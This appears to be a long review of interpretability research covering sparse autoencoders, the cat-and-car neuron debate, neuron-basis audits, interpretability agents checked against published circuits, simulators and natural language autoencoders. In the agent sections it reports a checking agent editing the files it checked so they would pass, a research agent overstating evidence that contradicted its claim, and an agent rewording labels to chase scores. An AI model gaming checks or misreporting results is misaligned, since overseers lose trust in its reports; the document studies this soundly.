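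Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable feature does less harm when researchers use SAEs to generate hypotheses. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can mark which headlines mention protests and check whether they do, without using the SAE again. This partly answers the complaint that features depend on the random seed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that recovering the same dictionary each time seems a "bare minimum" requirement, given uses such as steering and oversight. A researcher who wants hypotheses can manage with less consistency, and can combine suggestions from several runs.

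But the check only catches false suggestions. If no feature corresponds to the concept that drives clicks, the researcher has nothing to test and may settle for a weaker explanation. Claims about a model's computation also need interventions, as in the rhyming study.

Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a limited sense, for a concept that the researcher couldn't have named as the answer beforehand, even if the concept is familiar. Their example is surprise, which a researcher might not have thought to connect with clicks. Because researchers receive each discovery as an English label, this evidence supports using SAEs to search among concepts people already have, but doesn't show that SAEs can reveal new ones.

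### The model, the dictionary or the label

A feature might activate most strongly on a recipe, a tax form and a football report, while no proposed label predicts its activations. The label is at fault if the passages all contain numbered steps that the explainer overlooked. The dictionary is at fault if the SAE merged unrelated features or split a circular one. Or the model may group these texts together, either by a property that English has no word for or because of a pattern learned in training that serves no clear purpose.

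The label is the easiest of these to test. A researcher can relabel the same feature using new passages, a stronger explainer, or a description of its effect on the output. If a new label predicts unseen cases much better, the old one was at least part of the problem, but failing to find a better label doesn't rule that out.

A researcher can test the dictionary by training SAEs with other seeds, sizes and designs. A feature that reappears in designs with different assumptions is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. It is harder to tell what it means when a feature disappears, since the new dictionary may cover the same region with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect detection score, which suggests that problems in the dictionary cause some bad labels. But unstable features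 are also rarer and more often about fragments of words, and either could make them harder to label. The synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues allow a cleaner test because the true features are known, as they never are in a real language model.

The two available tests of the model itself are comparing it with an untrained copy and intervening on the feature. If similar features appear in the untrained copy, training probably didn't create them. If amplifying the feature changes the output in a consistent way, the feature can affect the model's behaviour, although the model may not normally use it at that strength.

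A feature could pass all these checks (it recurs across designs, is absent from the untrained copy and has consistent effects) and still have no label that works. It would then be a good candidate for a concept without an English name, but current tests can't rule out that it has an English description nobody has tried yet.

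## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

A unit that no single label fits may respond to several unrelated things, or to one thing that nobody has recognised. Researchers have defended both readings of the best-known example, neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that the neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They described it as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated inputs. The example is now a standard one, and AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* uses it to explain the term.

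Examples like this helped persuade researchers to turn from neurons to SAEs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

### The check in 2020

Olah and colleagues considered whether the neuron responded to something that cats and cars share. They used feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to increase a neuron's activation. The final image contains only what raised the activation, so it shows what can make the neuron respond. For 4e:55, the images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron responded to these separate things, "not some subtle shared feature".

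The researchers based their conclusion about 4e:55 on the visualisations, but they tested some other neurons more thoroughly. For neurons that detect curves, they also drew artificial curves, rotated photographs to see when the response faded, traced how earlier neurons produced the response and later ones used it, and rebuilt the detectors by setting the weights by hand.

The researchers knew that a neuron could respond to a single property nobody would have guessed. Some neurons in InceptionV1 had confused them at first. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

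They attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three features by using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To recover a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results and turns negative totals into zero. If only the first feature is present, the totals are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present together, the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both come out at half strength. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

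Olah and colleagues gave the example of a circuit in which a middle-layer neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no neuron just for cars, and the car signal goes to several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs. The researchers interpreted this as a way to save neurons, because later layers could still tell dogs from cars as long as the two did not appear together.

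This circuit was better evidence for superposition than 4e:55 was. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if a layer of two neurons represents "cat" as (0.71, 0.71) and "car" as (0.71, −0.71), the first neuron responds equally to both. But the two directions are at right angles, so the layer can represent both features without overlap.

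### A V shape

In the new account, 4e:55 detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report on the essay for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, lists pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the pointed fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat among the things that activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The report attributes the earlier mistake to the visualisation method. A program that only maximises activation can take shortcuts, and InceptionV1 had learned from so many photographs of cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the images. Cammarata's team kept the activations from its synthetic images closer to those that real photographs produce. The team also looked at what suppresses the neuron most, and used both extremes to work out what the neuron does.

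The V shape is a reasonable alternative, and the 2020 check could not rule it out. Any V in an image has some texture, so whiskers in the image don't show that the neuron needs whiskers to respond. But "V shape" is also a human phrase, which researchers chose after looking at what the neuron responds to. If the flames and the fireboat were among the images that suggested the idea, they can't also test it independently. The same applies to the circles.

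The phrase is more useful if it predicts responses to images that nobody has tried. Here are some tests on which the two accounts disagree:

| Test image | Should it activate the neuron if it detects cat faces, cat legs and car fronts? | Should it activate the neuron if it detects V shapes? |
|---|---|---|
| A folded sheet of paper, seen from the end | No | Yes |
| A cat with a round face | Yes | No |
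| A car with a flat, square front | Yes | No |
| Two parallel cat legs | Yes | No |

The legs matter because they were one of the three original cases, and the listed examples don't include them. Two legs can form a V, but often don't. The results might fall between the two accounts. If a round-faced cat activated the neuron half as strongly as a pointed one, both shape and fur would probably contribute. Researchers would have to specify before testing how wide the V can be and whether it can be upside down. Otherwise, they could stretch the phrase to cover most results.

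*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) makes a general case for such comparisons. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Many interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks, so Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives.

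Cammarata's team also reinterpreted the car circuit. The team argues that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera. Most of the training photographs that fit this description show dogs, so the visualisations looked like dogs. The team used AI agents to trace the signal and remove parts of the circuit, and found that the car signal continues from these neurons into the circuits that classify cars and dogs.

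The car signal therefore reaches later layers on either account. The dispute is over whether any later neuron recovers "car" from the particular pattern across the group, as superposition requires. Cammarata argues that none does, and knows of no second published circuit of the same form. This argument is stronger than the one based on the V shape because it is easier to refute. InceptionV1 is public, and a critic would only need to find one neuron that recovers "car" from the pattern.

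### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's general explanation for neurons that appear to be mixed is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron grows offshoots the way a branch grows smaller branches. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

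Under superposition, features share a neuron because they don't interfere with each other. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so the grouping reveals little about what the network has learned. In recursive generalization, each new response is close to one the neuron already had, so a researcher can trace how the grouping formed during training. Cammarata reports following the least legible neurons in a retrained InceptionV1 and finding that they came to respond to things similar to those they already responded to.

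However, a chain of small steps is easy to construct afterwards. 高 describes a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. With that much freedom, a person could probably connect any two photographs. The order of events in training is better evidence. If "diy" really links "iy" to "do it yourself", the neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to the full phrase.

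Another test would be to ask a language model to invent a chain between unrelated inputs taken from different neurons. If judges who don't know which chains were invented find them as convincing as the real ones, a chain's plausibility is no evidence that a neuron followed it.

Cammarata also changed the network itself. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. With architectural improvements made since 2014, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally easy to interpret, though smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

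In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. But each was interpretable and covered a broader range. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

These results count against the idea that a network short of neurons must combine unrelated things. They are less decisive about superposition in general, because the layer in the extreme test represents curves and circles, which appear in most photographs and often together. Superposition works poorly for such features because it depends on features rarely occurring together. A stronger test would shrink a later layer, where the features are objects such as cars and dogs.

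### What counts as one thing

Cammarata gives a rough estimate for language models, based on preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of its neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, the activation a is

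a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the neuron's input, g and u are learned weights, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Since w is fixed, positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions. A neuron with one job at each pole counts as two clean poles in the audit, though a count of whole neurons might call it mixed.

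Cammarata included an overall figure partly because early reviewers felt unanchored without one, but warns that it depends on thresholds for what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic when it activates strongly, and also to stories of other voyages and to steam engines when it activates more weakly. These weaker responses could be offshoots or separate jobs. An automated tool assigned this neuron unrelated jobs because it analyzed only the preceding text and did not identify that the neuron often detects that "boat" comes next.

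The estimate therefore can't be compared directly with the small share of neurons that OpenAI's labels explained well in 2023. Better tools and newer models may account for much of the difference, but the audit's test is also easier. A person can see that a neuron is about ships without being able to predict how strongly it will respond to each word.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, cites work on this problem by the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin. In 1985, they argued that similarity alone can't explain why some things form a concept and others don't, because any two things share endless properties. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both take up space and can fall off a table. Murphy and Medin proposed that people's theories about the world determine which properties matter. People may think a guest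 who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed is drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, although few would list swimming in clothes as a feature of drunkenness.

Finding a property that cat faces and car fronts share isn't enough to explain why the neuron responds to both, because they share several. Both are roughly symmetrical, for example, and both have a pair of bright round spots. The properties that matter are the ones the network uses, and the neuron's inputs may not reveal them.

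*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to a prompt about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron's automated label, which describes only what activates it, doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

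Looking at the output resolves much of the confusion here, but we still have to choose how to count the neuron's concepts. We would count one if we care about spelling and two if we care about people.

### Testing neurons by their effects

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small groups of neurons, or experts. To test how much weak activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in each token's chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A label that covers only these extremes can therefore describe most of what a neuron does for the model.

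Next, they grouped each neuron's activations by computational role. They traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later ones used it, then clustered these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect.

The method can separate things that a person might connect too readily. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare "Tornado" mode, which someone could easily explain by saying that Colorado has tornadoes. Researchers still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode, but they don't need a shared English word to do so. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

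Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A judge model then used the descriptions in several ways.

The judge predicted whether a neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text makes this an easy test, as in the earlier example about idioms. The score is also weak evidence of how the description would perform in ordinary use. Suppose the neuron activates on 100 passages out of 100,000, and the judge is wrong on 5% of passages of each kind. The judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 and wrongly pick out 4,995 of the others.

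Simulation is more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, replaced its strong activations with ones predicted token by token from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = (L_removed − L_simulated) / (L_removed − L_best)

Each L is the model's loss, and L_best is the loss after the largest repair the procedure allows. Recovery was 73%, so if removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the procedure could undo at most 8 of those units, the predicted activations would undo about 5.8. Unlike the correlation in OpenAI's original procedure, this measure gives most weight to the tokens where the neuron affects the model's predictions.

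The judge also wrote new text from the descriptions, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is the best answer to the objection that people fit descriptions to neurons after the fact, because the description led to a successful prediction about text the researchers had not seen. An equivalent test for 4e:55 would be to draw an unusually good V and check whether it activates the neuron more strongly than any photograph does. But even a record activation doesn't show that the description is complete, because a neuron that responded equally to V shapes and to some rare, unrelated object could pass the same test.

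### Neurons compared with SAEs

Evidence that neurons might be usable units appeared before Cammarata's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. On a subject-verb agreement test, about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour. They also studied multi-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Small groups of neurons represented the step from the city to the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

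*Literature Review*, a summary of the paper, attributes part of this result to RelP, a more precise method of estimating each neuron's effect. With the older method, neurons had looked worse than SAE features, so some of their apparent messiness came from the measurement, as Cammarata argues for InceptionV1. But a sparse circuit doesn't show that its neurons have only one meaning, because it covers their role in just one task.

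Neurons have a practical advantage because they come with the model, whereas an SAE has to be trained and its dictionary changes with the random seed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with selected neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

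Critics have questioned how far the results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched an expert that processes every token in the model they tested. If that expert is counted, their procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

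This weakens the claim that neurons are sparse, but it doesn't show that they are hard to interpret, since many neurons could each have a clear role. It also makes a full explanation harder to read, because nobody can review 286,000 descriptions for every token. The group plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results came from. One reason to interpret models is to anticipate what they will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be enough. The post suggests testing them on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These would also be good tests of recursive generalization. A neuron's history in training might explain its response to "do it yourself"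 and still be no guide to what it does with a string of random words.

Other researchers accept much of the case for neurons but still expect superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where information needs more compression, but not in the neurons that read from it. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, clean neurons are not evidence of clean directions in the residual stream, and researchers might still need SAEs or similar tools to find features there.

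## Research agents tested against published explanations

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons, and the agents ran experiments before writing anything. Such an agent chooses which cases to contrast, whereas people make that choice when an explainer writes its label in one pass. Someone still has to check the agent's conclusions, and one common check is whether they match the explanation that human researchers have published.

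### Agents that choose their own inputs

Early tests used functions whose workings were known. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 of them, and an agent could run each one on any inputs before describing it. Some functions did arithmetic or edited strings of letters. Others imitated neurons by scoring a word from 0 to 1 on how closely it related to a hidden concept, such as plants and botany.

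To grade a description of a hidden concept, a second model read it alongside three words, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU", and picked the word that fitted. The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of all functions adequately. On the hidden concepts it succeeded 56% of the time. GPT-4 succeeded 89% of the time when, instead of running experiments, it received ten words, two of them related to the concept, along with their scores. When the agent chose its own words, it tended to start with ones like "apple", "dog" and "car", which give no information about a function that responds to arachnids.

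FIND's 140 hidden concepts came from Wikidata, a public database, so each already had an English name. FIND could test whether an agent finds the right familiar concept, but not how it handles an unfamiliar one.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe InterpAgent, a system in which one agent finds features and another explains them. The explaining agent starts from a one-pass label. For each candidate label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, runs them through the model, and ranks the candidates on seven measures. It then revises the label for up to four rounds to fix its weakest points. For one feature, the one-pass label described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. All the revised labels mentioned informal French, which the original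 had missed.

A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison favored revision because each one-pass label was ranked against up to four revised ones. If five labels were ranked at random, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the one-pass label ranked first more often than the label from any single round of revision.

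The feature-finding agent compares groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish ones, and looks for features that are more active in one group. The prompts must already be labeled by group, so the agent can search only for categories that somebody has thought of.

The scoring method can also influence what an agent writes. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for 27 SAE features. One-pass labels averaged 83.8%, an agent's labels 81.6%, and human experts' labels 67.6%. One expert wrote that a feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That label got a detection score of 59%, while the one-pass label "The phrase 'so far'" got 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the qualifications in the experts' labels made them more accurate but harder for the scoring model to apply. As the researchers adjusted the agent's instructions,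 its labels drifted towards the style that scored well. In one run the agent reworded a label 45 times, trying to gain 2%, without investigating further.

### Six circuits with published answers

Published explanations offer a standard that doesn't depend on such scores. Comparing an agent's conclusions with them is known as replication-based evaluation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by a team that Haklay also led, applies this test to an agent and then examines why the results can mislead. The team used six circuits that other researchers had explained by hand:

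| Task | What the model must do | Model | Parts of the circuit | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Name who receives the drink | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Give an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 blocks of neurons | 2 |
| Acronyms | Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
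| Coloured objects | Give the colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Say what is in a given box | Llama-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of parts and 20 example prompts. Its four tools gave the position of each token in a prompt, showed which earlier tokens a head attends to, ran activation patching, and applied the logit lens, which translates a part's output into the tokens it would lead the model to predict. In each round, the agent wrote several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them. Across all runs it made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per analysis of a part.

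Claude then sorted the parts into groups, using only the descriptions and the evidence the agent had summarised. GPT-5 graded the descriptions by matching each to a published description for that circuit.

People influenced the vocabulary through both the agent's instructions and the judge's options. They instructed the agent to test whether each head passes on "semantic" or "positional" information, so it started with that distinction for every head. The judge had to choose from the published descriptions and could not report that the agent had found something else. A short list also makes a match easier. The greater-than circuit has only two published groups, one containing all its heads and the other all its blocks of neurons, so a judge can match a description to a group by recognizing which kind of part it refers to, without understanding the rest of the description.

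The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but a one-pass baseline did about as well. In the baseline, Claude wrote descriptions from a fixed set of results from the same tools, without choosing any experiments. The agent's extra experiments may have added little, or the grading may have failed to measure what they added. For one head in the circuit that produces "Mary", the agent tried sentences about companies as well as people, and concluded that the head works only for human names. This finding isn't in the published description, so the agent would have received the same credit without it.

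### Errors in the answer key

Sometimes the published description was doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the team checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head might behave more regularly on the sentences used in the original study, but as a general description the label leaves out more than half of what it does.

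The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem. Its prompts list the contents of several boxes and end with a phrase like "Box F contains the". The published account calls 40 of the circuit's heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object in the right box and copy it to the output. The team tested all 40 on 500 prompts. Only 12 attended most strongly to the right object more than half of the time, and one did so in 2% of cases. For another head, the logit lens gave a wrong object from the prompt as the top prediction 66% of the time. Some of these heads may still help to fetch the answer, but an agent that described them accurately could lose marks because its description didn't match the group's name.

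### Checking the research as well as the answer

An agent can also reach the published answer without doing the research. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, a general coding agent, to explain 31 circuits. Claude Code ran a causal intervention for only 15 of them, and for four it worked out the task from examples without loading the model. Yet it identified the tasks correctly 77% of the time, the same rate as an agent with a fixed routine for testing hypotheses.

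Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research and compares the results with the written report. They tried it on 30 projects, including an AI agent's attempt to replicate the circuit behind the answer "Mary". The research agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its claim. But the circuit on its own retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent had memorised the published result.

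The checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems human reviewers had identified, and another 51 they had missed. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of its checks, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code. In early tests it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

### Names the model already knew

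*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports a direct test for memorisation. When asked what it knew about the circuit behind "Mary", without any tools or web access, Claude listed the types of head with their functions and locations, including all four published S-inhibition heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit but got some locations wrong.

In the one-pass system, Claude described one head as implementing a "name mover" pattern, the term Wang and colleagues had introduced for that head. A recalled name can be correct, but it doesn't independently support the original explanation. If Wang and colleagues overlooked something, the model will probably repeat the omission, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

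Memorisation was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during its analyses that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions used different words from the published ones. It also made mistakes even though it could recite the answers. On entity tracking, Claude said it did not know the circuit, but it guessed a procedure much like the published one from a single example. Familiar tasks may have so few plausible explanations that it is hard to tell whether an agent found one through analysis or guessed it.

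To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, the team mixed noise into the tools' results for the task with Mary and John:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude saw the real results when α was 0 and only shuffled ones when α was 1. Accuracy hardly changed up to an α of 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the one-pass system, so memory alone can't explain their performance. Accuracy may have held steady up to 0.7 because Claude fell back on what it remembered, or because it recovered the real pattern from the noisy results.

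An invented example shows how the second could happen. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 each to "John" and "store", and shuffling moves the 0.8 to "store". With α at 0.6, "Mary" gets 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38 and "store" gets 0.52, so the wrong word has the highest value in this sentence. But if the shuffling differs between sentences, the wrong word with the highest value will change while the right name keeps a fairly high value, and a model that compares ten sentences could identify the right name.

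Claude could use the experiments to recognise which of the published types a head belongs to, and then describe that type from memory. This would fail once the results became too noisy, just as real reasoning from evidence would, so the drop above 0.7 also doesn't show that Claude found its own words for what it saw.

Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by using circuits that nobody had published explanations for. They took 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as calculating what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". They left out two versions of the indirect object task because a model might remember the answers. An agent had to describe each of the 163 parts and assign it one of five roles, such as "indicator" for a part that detects whether something is present. Khan and colleagues withheld the list of roles until the agent had finished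 testing its hypotheses, so that the agent wouldn't fit its findings to the list.

| Model behind the agent | Correct role | Quality of description (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 |

The short list of roles made the weakest agent look much better than it was, because choosing "mapper", the most common role, for every part would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test. The reference answers come from the programs, so they are more reliable than a researcher's interpretation. But people wrote those programs, so this benchmark, like FIND, contains only functions that a person had already specified.

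### Swapping the weights of two heads

The team behind *Pitfalls* proposed a test that needs no reference answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it reads from (the KQ weights) and another that determines what information it passes on (the OV weights). The test measures the distance between two heads, h₁ and h₂, as follows:

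1. Run the model on 40 examples of the task and record its probabilities for the next token.
2. Swap the KQ weights of the two heads, run the examples again, and measure how much the probabilities change.
3. Restore the KQ weights and do the same with the OV weights.
4. Average the two changes.

In symbols,

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical. If the square root of the JSD is 0.1 after swapping the KQ weights and 0.3 after swapping the OV weights, the distance is 0.2.

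The silhouette score then measures how well a proposed grouping fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75. If the values were the other way round, it would score −0.75 and probably belong in the other group. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads. The team reported results for five of the six circuits:

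| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (mean) | One-pass groups (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems' groups were much better than random, so their descriptions contained information about which heads act alike. The published groups scored highest or tied for highest on every circuit, but none came close to 1. The agent's best run beat the published grouping on three circuits, scoring 0.30 against 0.16 for acronyms, partly because it was picked from several runs.

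The distances can be interpreted in other ways. Two heads that barely affect the output would seem interchangeable even if they did different things. Conversely, two heads in different layers might do the same job but expect their input in different forms, so swapping their weights could disrupt both. The test is also of little use for a group with only one head, since it has no internal distances to measure. Four of the seven published groups for Pythia-160M have just one head, and one of those heads is the doubtful "previous-token head".

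The weight-swap test uses no words, so memorised names can't affect the score, but the test also can't be used to check whether a group's description is right. Swapping the descriptions of the name movers and the duplicate-token heads would change neither the distances nor the score. A high score could even support a group of heads whose shared function has no English name.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

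One way to test the words used to explain a model is to give a reader the explanation and see whether it helps them predict the model's answers. Researchers increasingly use a language model as the reader, or simulator. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined whether these simulators rely on the explanations.

The models to be explained were text classifiers that, for example, sorted film reviews by sentiment or biographies by profession. A simulator read a description of the task and, in most versions, 20 texts with the classifier's answers and an explanation. It then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 new texts. Poché and colleagues selected the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the true answer would therefore score about 0.5.

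On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they saw only the task and the class names, without an explanation or examples of the classifier's answers, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier on their own. Concept-based explanations typically added only one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators and lowered the fourth's scores. On average, simulators gave the same answer 77–90% of the time whichever version of the prompt they received. With film reviews, they mostly gave the true sentiment and matched the classifier only about half the time.

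The quality of the words made little difference to the scores. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed only "Scholarship", "Professor" and similar terms as evidence against it. Both methods scored 0.712 on this set of professions. A simulator with prior knowledge of what dentists do can make predictions without using either explanation. Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

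An earlier version of the test replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to prevent this. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by associating "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon". This contains no information about how the classifier works, but it reveals to the simulator what the hidden label means. It beat every real explanation method, scoring on average 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than no explanation.

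Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation as a control whenever the class names are hidden. They also advise using several simulators, selecting more cases where the classifier is wrong, and choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from general knowledge. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models might make better use of explanations. But larger models also know more about the tasks, so comparing their results with a no-explanation baseline is at least as important.

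The shortcut is less of a threat when a simulator predicts a single neuron's activations, because general knowledge rarely reveals what a particular neuron responds to. It matters more for explanations of a whole circuit, because any capable language model can predict that the sentence about Mary and John ends with "Mary", regardless of how the heads that produce the answer were explained to it.

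## Explanations written in free text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to rebuild an activation from its explanation, which is a harder test than predicting the word "Mary". Anthropic released NLAs in May 2026. An NLA describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English, without a list of concepts or an SAE's dictionary of numbered features that still need labels.

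### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, each adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation. The reconstructor reads only that explanation and estimates the original activation. With h as the activation, z as a text that the verbalizer V writes about it, and R as the reconstructor, the loss is

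L = E‖h − R(z)‖², where z ~ V(h)

E is the average over many activations and over the different texts that V might write for each. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄, regardless of the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always outputting h̄ gave an average error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

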